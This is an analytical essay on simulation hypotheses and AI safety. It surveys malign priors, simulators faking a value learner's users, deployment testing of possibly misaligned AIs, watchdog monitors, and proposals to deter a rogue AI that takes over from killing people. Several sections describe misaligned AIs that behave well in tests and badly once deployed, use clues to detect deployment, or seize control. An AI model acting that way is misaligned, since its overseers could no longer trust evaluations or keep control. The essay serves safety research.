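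One participant proposed ignoring all threats while accepting offers that benefit both sides, but could not derive the rule from any existing decision theory. The rule requires an agent to tell threats from offers, and the difference can depend on motives. An AI's offer to stop torturing people in exchange for payment is blackmail if it is torturing them to extract the payment, but a trade if it enjoys torturing them and would do it anyway. An agent that misjudges the motive may refuse a bargain that would have helped everyone, or pay a blackmailer and attract more of them.

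Another reader suggested outnumbering the AI's copies. Dave could promise that if humanity ever builds a trustworthy superintelligence, he will ask it to run far more copies of this conversation and reward the copies of him that refused. The superintelligence could outnumber the boxed AI's copies because it might have a large part of a galaxy to compute with, while the boxed AI has one computer. This is Elga's brain race, except that Dave's move is a promise to act much later.

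### A system that is still learning its values

Dave knows what he cares about, but Kosoy objected that an AI system may not, and that weighing by stakes then fails. She accepts the argument for an agent that already knows its utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome. Such an agent should see that its instances outside the simulation have much more influence, and act as if it were one of them. She adds that it doesn't need the full updateless theory to reach this conclusion, because the ordinary hypotheses outweigh the others despite their low probability, as long as much more is at stake in them.

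But many proposed designs use value learning, in which the system starts out not knowing what it should want and infers it from evidence about people. Such a system can't use the stakes to overrule its belief that it is simulated, because it learns what the stakes are from evidence that the simulators may have faked.

In Kosoy's example, an alien superintelligence called Mu has a strong incentive to simulate our AI. The AI learns by inverse reinforcement learning, which means it infers what people want from what they do. If it believes it is probably in Mu's simulation, it should also believe that the people it is watching are probably "mumans", agents that share Mu's values and pretend to be human in order to take over the learning process. Mumans behave just as humans would until it suits them to stop, so nothing the AI has seen helps it distinguish the two, and its best estimate of its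 users' values becomes Mu's values.

In the earlier arithmetic, the water system could compare a gain of 1 with a loss of 1,000,000 because both figures came from the one set of values it already had. The learning system has two candidate sets and no common unit for comparing them. The flood is a disaster by human values but may be a triumph by Mu's. One way to create a common unit is to treat the gap between the best and worst outcomes as equally large under both sets. The choice then depends only on the probabilities, which favour Mu by 999 to 1.

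An AI that acts as if it were unsimulated could even make things worse. Suppose it becomes convinced that its true values are Mu's, and reasons that its choices matter mostly through its instance outside the simulation. It will want that instance to use its influence in the unsimulated world on Mu's behalf.

A commenter replied that Mu can tamper only with the AIs it simulates. If every instance ignores simulation hypotheses, the simulated ones will study mumans and learn false values, but the unsimulated original will study real humans and learn what they want. On this view, Mu has no influence over the original unless the original chooses to think about Mu.

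The reply was that nobody knows how to specify which hypotheses the AI should ignore. The commenter accepted that they had overlooked this difficulty.

It is easy to underestimate how hard it is to rule out simulation hypotheses, because people readily recognise a simulation story. A learning system's hypotheses aren't labelled, and a rule against worlds in which somebody computes the AI's observations would exclude too much. Software processes a real camera's pictures before the AI sees them, and the AI's designers may run it in an artificial environment, where it would be right to think that somebody was computing its surroundings. A narrower rule, against worlds in which somebody computes its observations *in order to deceive it*, would require the AI to judge the intentions of beings it has only inferred, and would also stop it from noticing an ordinary human fraudster.

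An AI that understands ordinary language might be able to follow the instruction "assume that your users are the people they appear to be" without a formal definition. This would probably cover the cases its designers had in mind. But the designers would be relying on the AI's interpretation of the instruction, and Kosoy's objection is about systems whose interpretation of their users is already wrong. Another participant in the exchange agreed that updateless reasoning solves some of the problems, but thought that every credible proposal for inferring a utility function from evidence still involves something like the universal prior.

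### When the simulator acts on what it sees

Weighing by stakes assumes that a copy's choice has little effect outside its simulation. That is wrong if the simulator lives in the same world as the original and uses the copy's behaviour to decide how to treat the original. Game theorists have studied such cases, and their results show when an agent benefits from acting as if it is not simulated. They don't address Kosoy's objection, because the agents they study have fixed and known goals.

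Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice can't tell whether it has, so in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own) she keeps her money in the bank.

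Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. The AI can't tell whether it is in the simulation, or can't act on the knowledge. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are now as follows:

| Alice's choice | The AI cooperates | The AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it blindly | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
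| Simulate it, then decide | Alice 18, Bobble 25 | Alice −7, Bobble 0 |
| Walk away | Alice 0, Bobble 0 | Alice 0, Bobble 0 |

In a new equilibrium, Bobble's AI steals 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. In thousands of dollars, trusting blindly earns her an average of 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25, and simulating earns her 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25, so she is indifferent between them. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, and stealing also averages 25 because it brings in 150 one time in six. On average, Alice is $16,250 better off than if she had walked away, and Bobble is $25,000 better off.

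If simulation becomes cheaper, Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between stealing and being honest. But Bobble's AI steals less often, and when a simulation costs $1,000, it steals only 1% of the time.

The AI has to take the simulation into account even though nobody rewards or punishes its simulated copy and Bobble cares only about real money. If the AI always served Bobble's interests as if it were unsimulated, it would steal every time. Alice would see this in the simulation and walk away, and Bobble would earn nothing.

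The main theorem about players' welfare generalizes the example to games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other. If simulating the untrusted player reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game has an equilibrium with simulation in which both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium without it. The theorem also requires a technical condition about ties between the simulator's best replies.

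Outside such games, simulation can do harm. Kovařík and colleagues describe two partners who start a business, after which one of them locks her share of the profits behind a four-letter password. Her partner could try to guess it, but a wrong guess would put him in prison, so he doesn't try, and both profit. If he could easily simulate her, he would learn the password and steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to start the business, leaving both worse off. In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the ability to simulate can't help the simulated player. These results assume that the simulation is perfect and that the code is the agent's own, but a company in Bobble's position might share an honest version of its AI and deploy a different one.

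### Simulations inside simulations

Alice simulates Bobble's AI, but the AI can't simulate her. By contrast, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider two AI agents that watch a simulation of themselves before they act in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For example, each might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

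A single simulation doesn't help, because agents who have just watched one know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect. The simulated agents are therefore given a simulation to watch as well, and so on down. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device won't run another simulation. The deepest pair acts first, and each pair above it acts after seeing everything that happened below. Only the choices of the real pair, at the top, affect the payoffs.

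An agent that has watched five levels of simulation can't tell how many levels are above it. There is a 1% chance that there are none, in which case it is real. Suppose that both agents cooperate until they see anyone defect, and defect from then on. If everyone below has cooperated and this agent defects, it gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above see the defection and defect too, so the real pair get 1 each. The expected payoff from defecting is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating, so the agent cooperates. Two agents that both acted as if they were unsimulated would defect and get 1 each.

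The central theorem is that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with each round counting slightly less than the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. Results about repeated games therefore apply, including the "folk theorem", under which almost any possible outcome can be an equilibrium if further simulations are likely enough and each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, one agent might demand the right to defect against a cooperating opponent whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten, and refuse to cooperate at all unless the opponent accepts. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. According to the paper, most uses would probably be beneficial in practice, because people would have to agree to take part.

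These agents care only about the real world, even when they are copies. They don't mind what happens to a simulated agent, so Elga's Philosophy Defense Force could not influence them. Joint simulation does influence them, because a copy's defection changes what the real opponent does. The result is the same under both ways of counting copies, although the two gave very different answers for Christiano's imitator. They agree here because an agent that has to choose knows how many simulations are below it, and each possible stack contains at most one pair with that number.

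The mechanism requires copies that can't tell they are copies. In one example from the paper, such copies are easy to make. Two donors each send a program to a trusted third party, who uses the programs to decide how much each donor will give to a charity. The programs receive only a list of numbers from earlier simulations. If they had to log in to the donors' bank accounts to make the payments, the third party would have to imitate the banks convincingly.

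It also requires someone in the agent's world to respond to what the copies do. A superintelligence in an unreachable part of the universe can learn from its copies how our AI would behave, but it can't withdraw a partnership or refuse to hire our AI, so our AI loses nothing in its own world by ignoring it. Such a simulator can offer only rewards inside the simulation or changes in its own part of the universe, and these matter only to an agent that values them.

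### Tests that an agent cannot recognise

An AI's own developers can respond to what they see, because they decide whether to use the system. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a principal who tests an AI in several simulations of a task before deciding whether to deploy it on the real one. The AI may be aligned, sharing the principal's goals, or misaligned. If she deploys it, she gains G if it behaves well and loses 1 if it behaves badly. A misaligned AI loses 1 if it behaves well in deployment and gains R if it behaves badly. Both get zero if she doesn't deploy it.

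An AI that can recognise a test will behave well until deployment and badly afterwards. The principal therefore erases its memory between tasks and makes the tests look like the real thing. She runs N tests and deploys the AI only if it behaves well in all of them. Since every occasion looks the same, the AI can only choose a probability p of behaving well each time. A misaligned AI's expected payoff is

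p^N × [(1 − p)R − p],

which is highest when

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

Suppose R is 9. With one test, the misaligned AI behaves well, and so passes, 45% of the time. With nine tests, it behaves well 81% of the time but has only a 15% chance of passing them all. With 99 tests, it behaves well 89% of the time, and its chance of passing them all is about one in 92,000. An AI that always acted as if it were deployed would fail the first test, while one that always behaved well would pass every test and then get a payoff of −1.

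Chen and colleagues prove that a principal who can commit to a deployment rule can get as close as she likes to the best available result by adding tests. If R is no more than 1/G, this means catching nearly every misaligned AI. If R is larger, she does better to deploy misaligned systems too, and to set the pass mark so that they behave well almost R/(R + 1) of the time, which is 90% in the example. If she can't commit, she can still catch misaligned systems but can't make them behave this well, because a misaligned system would have no reason to behave well once she had decided to deploy it for certain.

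If the principal in this model can't commit, testing can help her only if the AI is forgetful. When the AI remembers every earlier task, she can do no better than to ignore testing and rely on her initial opinion of the AI. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) likewise includes a game in which giving Bobble's AI a perfect memory hurts both players. Designers may also have unrelated reasons to build forgetful systems. For example, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) suggests a medical AI that looks for possible blood donors and deletes what it knows about patients it finds unsuitable.

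Chen and colleagues also allow for an AI that picks up clues about whether a task is real. If the developer commits to deploying only after perfect results, enough tests still catch nearly every misaligned AI, even when the clues are quite accurate, as long as each clue sometimes appears in tests. If a clue appears only in deployment, the proof no longer applies, and a misaligned AI that knows the clue can behave perfectly until the clue appears.

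## Whether a system can be made indifferent or averse to being simulated

A designer who worries about simulators might want any of the following from an AI system:

- *Indifference*: the system gives no weight to what happens inside simulations.
- *Aversion*: the system dislikes being simulated and would give something up to avoid it.
- *Being a poor target*: the system behaves in such a way that nobody gains by simulating it.

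Being indifferent to simulation, being averse to it, and being a poor target for simulators lead to different behaviour. Suppose simulators offer the water system a reward for opening the sluice. An indifferent system ignores the offer because it gives no weight to a copy's reward. An averse system might accept it, and might also accept an offer to stop the simulation. A system that is a poor target keeps the sluice shut whatever it believes, so the simulators have no reason to make an offer.

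A system that is indifferent to rewards can still be a worthwhile target for simulators. Matolcsi's Oracle is such a system, and simulators can gain a planet by changing what it predicts.

### Would a dislike of simulation deter anyone?

Making an AI hate being simulated could give simulators a way to threaten it, rather than a reason to leave it alone. This argument extends the earlier reasoning about threats and does not come from any of the proposals described below. Suppose the water system dislikes the existence of each copy of itself by 1 unit and dislikes a flood by 1,000,000 units. The simulators can then threaten to run two million copies unless it opens the sluice. They don't need to torture anyone, since running the copies is the punishment. A system without the dislike would have no reason to fear this threat.

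An AI's dislike of being simulated does little to deter simulators. A distant superintelligence that wants the sluice open has no reason to care whether the copies it runs are content. It will be deterred only if the dislike makes the AI refuse to cooperate, and a designer could build in that refusal without the dislike. Kind simulators might still respect the AI's wishes, and simulators within its reach might fear retaliation. But those within reach would include the AI's own developers, who have good reasons to test it in artificial environments.

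Trying to be a poor target for simulation is more promising. One forum participant wondered whether to make himself more interesting, perhaps by getting his name into a prizewinning author's novel, so that future civilisations would simulate him more often. He then asked instead how to make them less likely to create copies of him that did not know where they were.

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* says that the simulation hypothesis is most probable for an agent that takes the simulation into account and least probable for one that ignores it.

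Another comment there objects that an agent can't simply decide to act independently of its beliefs on the grounds that they work against it, since that is also a belief. This is a difficulty for an agent that notices the danger partway through its reasoning, but less of a problem for a designer, who can decide how the agent will respond before it has any beliefs.

### Discounting unrealistic worlds

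Stuart Armstrong, who described the boxed AI that threatens its keeper, also proposed a way to make an AI largely indifferent to simulations. The proposal grew out of his earlier idea for preventing acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate each do what the other wants because they expect the other to do the same. In the earlier design, a random event X determines whether the AI is switched on, and the AI values only the extra good that results from its being on. A distant agent can't observe X, so it would offer the same deal either way. The AI gives the deal's benefit no weight because the benefit would occur whether or not the AI was on.

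This fails if the AI may be in a simulation, because the event X could then happen inside the simulation, where the simulators can see it and respond. Armstrong proposes writing some physics into the AI's utility function U, so that the AI values human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics, will last for many trillions of years and limits how fast information can travel. A simulation that uses little computation would not qualify. In Armstrong's view, a simulation detailed enough to qualify would be as good as a real world, and the people in it would matter morally.

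A strict version of this rule would make the AI incompetent in any world that broke the known laws. If the voice of God boomed from every electron in the universe, the AI would treat it as an unlikely quantum fluke, because nothing it did would matter in a world where the voice was genuine. Armstrong therefore suggests multiplying U by a realism score r(w), which is close to 1 for a very plausible world w and much lower for a miraculous or obviously simulated one. The AI then chooses the act a with the highest value of

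Σ P(w) × r(w) × U(a, w),

where the sum covers every world w that it considers possible, and P(w) is its probability for that world.

Suppose there are only two worlds, and the simulated one gets a realism score of one in a million:

| World | Probability P | Realism r | P × r | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Simulated | 0.999 | 0.000001 | about 0.000001 | 0.1% |

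The system still believes that it is almost certainly simulated, but it makes the same choices as a system that has no realism score and is 99.9% sure that it is not simulated. This is because only the product of P and r enters the sum, so reducing r by some factor has the same effect as reducing the prior probability by that factor. Armstrong points out this equivalence, which holds as long as the AI can't change r by its own actions.

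The water system opened the sluice for a reward of 10,000. With the realism score, that reward adds about 0.01 to the sum, compared with a loss of 1,000 from the flood, so the sluice stays shut. To outweigh the flood, the simulators would have to offer about a billion. Armstrong recommends capping U at a level low enough that the AI can easily come within about 10% of it. If the cap in this example is well below a billion, the simulators cannot promise a reward large enough to get the sluice opened.

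He is clear that every solution of this kind has drawbacks. If the system is one of the 999 copies, it turns down a reward worth 10,000 to it. If the simulation contains people who can suffer, it gives their interests a millionth of the weight it would give them elsewhere. The discount also slows its learning, because evidence for the simulation has to be about a thousand times stronger before the two worlds in the table have equal weight.

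If the AI can affect r, the score may turn indifference into something like aversion. Suppose its world is worth 100 and has a realism score of 0.01, for a product of 1. If the AI gave up half of that value to remove signs of simulation and raised the score to 0.1, the product would be 50 × 0.1, or 5. It would therefore make its world worse in order to make it look more realistic. If U is negative, the AI gains by making its world look less realistic. Armstrong's post doesn't work through these cases, but they show why r should depend on facts that the AI can't alter.

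A realism score on utility also doesn't protect a pure predictor. Christiano's imitator and Matolcsi's Oracle don't choose between outcomes, so they have no utility function U for the score to multiply. Their designers would have to change the prior itself. So would the designers of a value learner, which could otherwise learn its values from the people in the simulation before the score had any effect.

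### An atheist prior

Kosoy calls a prior that excludes simulators an "atheist prior". If someone could write it down, it would protect predictors and value learners as well as agents with known goals. As with the earlier suggestion that an AI should ignore simulation hypotheses, it is hard to specify which hypotheses those are. Even with a perfect definition of a simulator, we would still have to find simulators in programs' code. The same program can be written in endlessly many ways, and no general procedure can determine from the code everything a program will do.

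A filter that removes most malign hypotheses may still fail. In the invented table of program lengths, the simulated hypothesis had a lead of 20 bits, which gives odds of about a million to one. Removing 99.9% of the malign weight reduces those odds to about 1,000 to 1, so the agent remains almost as sure as before that it is simulated. To make the odds even, the filter can miss no more than about one millionth of the malign weight.

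A filter could also be too strict. Kosoy asks what an AI should think if metacosmology explained the exact value of a physical constant, perhaps because simulators like worlds with that value, and no other theory did. She suggests that reasoning about simulators would then be perfectly rational. An AI with an absolute ban on such reasoning could never accept this evidence, but one with a finite penalty could. A hypothesis penalised by 40 bits could make up the difference by correctly predicting about twelve decimal digits that its rivals could not.

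In the same exchange, a sceptic doubted that programmers would have such fine control over an AI's hypotheses. He said that human genes don't build in any particular rule for connecting physics to experience, and that people learn whatever rules they have. Kosoy answered that programmers do control the hypotheses, because they write specific code that works well for some and badly for others. This is true, but choosing a learning algorithm gives programmers much less control than they would need to delete every hypothesis that contains a deceiver.

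### Describing the agent as part of the world

An atheist prior removes malign hypotheses one by one. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) instead aims to remove their advantage, which is that simulators can offer the agent a shorter bridge rule. A physicalist agent's hypotheses contain no bridge rule. The agent describes the universe from the outside and then looks for itself in that description.

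The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory lets an agent use a set of probability distributions instead of just one, because an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains it. If the agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%, it evaluates each option at whichever chance in that range is worst for that option, then chooses the option with the best worst case.

Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of programs. These are linked. For example, if a computer is working out 7 × 9, the number on its screen depends on the answer. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* uses these links to determine which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the universe would look different if the program's output were different.

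Kosoy explained to Filan how an agent can work out whether a hypothesis about the universe includes it. Suppose the agent knows its own source code and wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It imagines that its code, on receiving the image of a red room, outputs "raise the left hand", and then that it outputs "raise the right hand". If the physical universe looks different in the two cases, something in that universe is running the agent's code on that image, so the hypothesis predicts the red room. If the universe contains only drifting dust, it looks the same in both cases, and the agent isn't there. If a robot with this code has a 30% chance of being switched on, the two cases look alike 70% of the time, and the universe runs the code with a probability of 30%.

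In the invented table, the ordinary hypothesis needed 250 bits to point to the agent's data and the simulated one needed 230. Without those pointers, both hypotheses are 400 bits long, and the simulated one loses its advantage. A critic doubted that describing the agent as part of the world would be enough. Safeguards that rely on an AI's remaining doubt stop working once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the true hypothesis can be at most about 30 bits longer than they are. Kosoy replied that without bridge rules only the laws of physics are left, and asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about them that the true hypothesis doesn't. In the table, however, both worlds had the same laws. If the simulators lived in a world with much simpler laws, such as Xu's Game of Life, the simulated hypothesis might still be shorter.

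The number of copies has no effect on a physicalist agent. Kosoy's reason is that nobody can say what counts as a copy. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies, but it is unclear whether the same is true of two servers side by side, or of one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. In her theory, a universe either runs the agent on a given input or doesn't, perhaps with some probability in between, so an attacker gains nothing by running a million copies instead of ten.

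Kosoy also makes the agent take responsibility for its output only if the universe has run it through the whole sequence of observations and actions that it remembers. If a copy starts with an invented past, the agent treats whatever that copy does as an outside event. This rule excludes some simulations that take little compute, but apparently not the copies in Christiano's example, because they start from A's true state and the original has already lived through that history in the same universe. Simulators elsewhere could satisfy the rule by running the agent from the beginning.

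She conjectures, but has not proved, that the theory also rules out cases where an AI is convinced that it is simulated while its user, who sees the same world, has no reason to agree. Two physicalist agents in one universe should come to share their beliefs, because neither treats its own viewpoint as special.

Ordinary learning systems might also discover physicalism by themselves, as one hypothesis among many. Kosoy at first described this as a possible source of protection. She later worried that it could replace one danger with a worse one, because the hypothesis would itself be an agent with its own goals, such as making itself look probable.

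### Can a physicalist agent dislike being simulated?

A physicalist agent is not indifferent to simulations, because it cares about which computations happen and what they output, regardless of what carries them out. If it wants people to flourish, a faithful simulation of flourishing people satisfies it as fully as a physical city of them does. Simulators can therefore still bribe it by running the computations it values.

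In the original theory, the agent could not be averse to being simulated either. Its preferences had to satisfy a *monotonicity principle*, under which running more programs could never make it worse off. The agent could therefore want the universe to run a happy life but not to stop running a miserable one, and for the same reason it could not prefer that nobody run a copy of its own program.

The principle follows from how the original bridge transform handles ignorance. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can never be certain that one isn't, because its description of the universe may leave out finer detail. For all it knows, there may be things smaller than quantum fields whose motions compute a great deal of suffering. The agent judges each policy by its worst case, and the unwanted program is always running in that case, so nothing the agent does can help.

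Kosoy called the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. A year after publishing the theory, she still thought that its conflict with human preferences was the strongest objection, and that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

Marcus Ogren's *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (April 2025) presents mathematics by Kosoy that removes the restriction. It replaces the original operation with a "conservative" bridge transform, which in effect assumes that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must be. Hypotheses can now include the claim that a certain program is not running, so an agent can prefer that it not run.

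The new transform also behaves oddly when the agent starts with no idea how computations and physics are related. The old transform leaves every possibility open, including that every program is running, while the new one rules out any connection between computations and physics. If the agent then learns more, excluded possibilities can come back. According to the post, the theory also still lacks *regret bounds*, guarantees on how much worse an agent does than one that knew the truth from the start. Kosoy suspects that the lesson of the old principle will reappear in those bounds, because an agent still can't confidently learn that a program is not running.

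The newer theory thus allows an agent to dislike certain computations, but a dislike of being simulated is hard to express in those terms because the original and a perfect copy are the same program with the same input. To object only to the copy, the agent would have to object to something that accompanies it, such as the program that makes up the simulator's own thinking. The agent could never have enough evidence to be sure that no such program was running.

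The old restriction also affected how an agent would respond to threats, which the post doesn't discuss. According to *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a selfish agent under the old rules could care only about its best-off copy. Threatening to torture some of its copies would therefore not influence it as long as one copy was doing well, though a promise to put a single copy in paradise might influence it a great deal. The new rules allow the agent to care about its other copies, which makes its preferences more like a human's but also lets blackmailers influence it by threatening those copies.

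### Asking who made the agent

Kosoy has used physicalism to design a filter for simulators called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). In her review of the theory a year after its publication, she described PreDCA as the most promising approach to alignment that she knew.

For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI identifies its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented the AI's code from running. The engineers who built the AI are precursors, because they could have built something else. In a simulation hypothesis, the simulators are precursors too. The AI discards any hypothesis that includes a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. In the remaining hypotheses, it identifies the human precursors, infers what they want and acts on a combination of their wishes.

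This gives an atheist prior a definite test. The AI only needs to judge which agents could have prevented its own existence, not whether a world seems artificial. But the test fails if a hypothesis implies that the simulators certainly create the AI, because supposing that they don't contradicts the hypothesis and leaves no consistent case to examine. Kosoy suggests also checking vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open whether the simulators create the AI.

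She lists other weaknesses. The definition of a precursor may have serious gaps. She has no concrete plan for building the classifier that separates humans from simulators, and expects that building it will require knowledge from outside computer science. Once the AI is confident that it has identified its precursors correctly, it will defer to its users only as far as their inferred wishes require.

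To help the AI serve its user instead of everyone who ever lived, Kosoy proposes choosing the "nearest" precursor, the one that most quickly sees and affects what the AI does. One reader asked whether simulators could delay the user's signals slightly and take the user's place. Kosoy answered that they can't add this delay, because a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can observe, including the user's replies. She was more concerned about a simulation that represents the user too crudely to count as an agent. If her conjecture about agreement is true, the AI might not need the filter, since it would believe only hypotheses that its user should believe too.

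### Fixes for a system that learns from people

Most of these proposals require a designer to specify an AI's utility function or its prior. In the post about the imitator A, Christiano looks for ways to protect a system whose reasoning is produced by training. He lists them roughly from least to most promising, and thinks they are much more reassuring together than any one is alone.

His first suggestion is to train A on cases where almost all of its copies turn out not to matter. The developers choose one computer as the "real" one, run many copies of A on other machines and later delete them. They also save A's state, restore A to earlier states and always return it to its real history in the end. A should learn to predict that it is on the real computer with its real history, even when nearly all the copies in its position are not.

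But A may learn a different rule that fits the training equally well, such as "I am the copy whose experiences nobody will erase". An attacker could exploit that rule by not erasing his copies of A. He could also simulate all of A's training, including the "real" computer. Christiano doubts that this fix is a good idea, though he thinks it may illustrate some useful principles.

Another approach is to give A an explicit model of its user. If a program could reproduce the user's judgement, perhaps by emulating a brain, "what the user would do" would mean that program's output, and it wouldn't matter who was at the keyboard. It might be enough for the program to predict which actions a human would consider catastrophic.

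If the program took too much computation to run often, though, A would have to guess its output. A might then suspect that a simulator had tampered with the code, and could dismiss that suspicion only if it understood the code well. Simulators might also influence A from within, because a part of A that learns by predicting its own training signals could start predicting the signals a simulator would send.

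The next fix accepts that systems will make mistakes and tries to limit them by sharing corrections. Suppose a million systems each make a decision at once and humans check 1% of the decisions. About 10,000 systems receive feedback, and all million can learn from it before the next decision. No single system should be able to do much damage. Christiano mainly worries that many systems might fail in a way that changes their later behaviour, turning a brief error into a long period of malicious action. Designers could make dangerous actions slow enough for corrections to arrive first, but he thinks a world that depended on this would feel "unreasonably precarious".

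He has more hope for a *watchdog*, a second system that decides when to ask a human. It stops and asks if it sees even a 0.0001% chance that the user would judge an action to be a critical failure. The watchdog may also believe that it is simulated, but it only has to leave a small chance that it isn't. Asking an unnecessary question in a simulation does almost no harm, while asking in the unsimulated world may prevent a disaster.

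The threshold of 0.0001% is one in a million, or about the chance of guessing 20 coin flips in a row. Christiano says the watchdog therefore needs to be able to learn that it is unsimulated from about 20 coin flips' worth of evidence. If it is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, it still assigns a one in 100,000 chance to a real user being horrified, which is ten times the threshold, so it asks. If it is certain that ten million copies exist and divides its belief evenly among them and the original, the chance it assigns to being the original falls to about one in ten million, and it stays silent. A 20-bit lead for the simulation hypothesis, as in the invented table, would put the chance it assigns to being unsimulated just below the threshold.

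A lower threshold would give more protection, but the watchdog would raise more false alarms. Christiano also wonders whether constant monitoring would take too much computation and whether anyone can build a watchdog that is cautious enough. He guesses that people can mostly solve these problems.

Christiano considers it most promising to influence how the system thinks. The human whom A imitates doesn't wonder whether a message came through a simulated computer, and ideally A wouldn't either. Christiano wants A to know that copies of it may exist and still do what the human would do. That would make A a poor target without requiring it to have any particular view about simulations or any feelings about being in one.

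Developers have to see how a system reasons before they can train it to reason differently. If they can't, the outcome depends on whichever habits training happens to produce. The sceptic who doubted that programmers could control an AI's hypotheses had a similar proposal, which was to train the AI to find it unpleasant to rebuild its whole picture of the world from arguments about observers and simulations. When such reasoning seemed useful for some other purpose, the AI would halt and ask for guidance. He thought this might be good enough for a system that helps to build safer successors, though perhaps not for a superintelligence. Kosoy could imagine such training but said it would not be trivial.

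## The case for using simulations to restrain an AI

Making an AI indifferent to simulations might remove a way of restraining it. An AI willing to flood a neighbourhood to please distant simulators might also spare its makers' lives for a similar reason if it escaped their control.

In 2007, Rolf Nelson, whom Yudkowsky credits with an early form of probable environment hacking, proposed on the SL4 message board that the effect be used to restrain an AI. People can do little once they have lost control of an AI. But before they know whether they will lose control, they can promise that if their civilisation survives, it will simulate the rogue AIs it might have built and reward those that spare their makers. A rogue AI that knew of the promise would have to consider that it might be in one of those simulations.

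Figures from a later discussion of the proposal show how this could work. Suppose a rogue AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it is simulated. By sparing people, it would lose 10 units if unsimulated and gain 10 if simulated. By killing them, it would gain 50 if unsimulated and lose 100 if simulated. On average, it would gain nothing by sparing them and lose 25 by killing them, so it spares them. If its designers had taught it to divide all gains and losses in a simulation by a thousand, it would lose about 5 on average by sparing them and gain about 25 by killing them.

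The rogue AI in that discussion wants only to see a certain calculation finished. This suits the proposal, because to the AI a calculation finished inside a simulation is as good as one finished outside. An AI that wanted physical resources would care more about who controls the computer running the simulation. One participant suggested a direct trade instead, in which the AI spares people here and the survivors in another world do what it wants there. The same participant worried that a surviving civilisation might use up all its resources satisfying every possible rogue AI.

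An AI that takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation may restrain itself to please the simulators, whether or not they exist. Bostrom called this effect "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. How much it protects people depends on what the AI thinks the simulators want, so a more definite proposal has to specify who the simulators are and what they would reward.

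### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi gave a detailed version of this argument in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). In his version, the simulators are descendants of a civilisation like ours that built an aligned superintelligence (one that shared its makers' goals) and then settled a large part of the universe. They spend a small fraction of their resources simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. Present-day humans don't have to build the simulations themselves, so the argument avoids the objection that a superintelligence would see through any simulation we could build.

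In some of the simulations, a rogue AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does. It may stop people from building other dangerous AIs, but otherwise it must not harm them. It must also change its own code so that it never will, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It can do as it likes with the rest of the universe. If it meets these conditions, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the unsimulated world. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on. Matolcsi would deduct planets in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over, but would still give it two if it permanently left some people alive and free.

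The AI is young, so it can't tell whether it is simulated. It is just capable enough to take over the world and has not yet built far more intelligent successors. The simulators have a mature superintelligence to help them and can interfere with the AI's senses, or even its thinking. The AI doesn't know how much computing power the outside world contains, or whether it has the same physics. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the simulators could let life evolve on physical planets under a false sky.

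The AI has to bind itself before it becomes much more intelligent or starts testing whether it is simulated. An unsimulated AI that conquers galaxies will grow more confident that it is unsimulated, since few simulators would bother to compute so much. But by then it will have made itself unable to harm people on Earth.

Matolcsi regards this as a form of acausal trade, in which people in worlds where things went well give up planets to save people in worlds where things went badly. He admits that this is a bad trade for anyone who wants as much happiness as possible in the universe, since it gives up ten planets to save one. He would still accept it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

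### How sure the AI must be

Let c be the AI's credence that it is in a simulation of this kind. Let L be the resources it loses by sparing Earth if it is unsimulated, and G the resources the simulators give it for sparing Earth if it is in such a simulation. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and weighs the stakes as the water system did, it should spare Earth when c is greater than L / (L + G). For example, if L is one planet and G is ten, c must be greater than 1/11, or about 9%.

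People in this debate often quote a far smaller number. Yudkowsky calculated that a superintelligence that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light by leaving a gap for Earth. He was arguing that the small size of the loss is no reason to expect an AI to accept it. *Alignment by default* (2024) replies that the AI would probably assign a much higher probability than that to being in a test of whether it would spare its makers.

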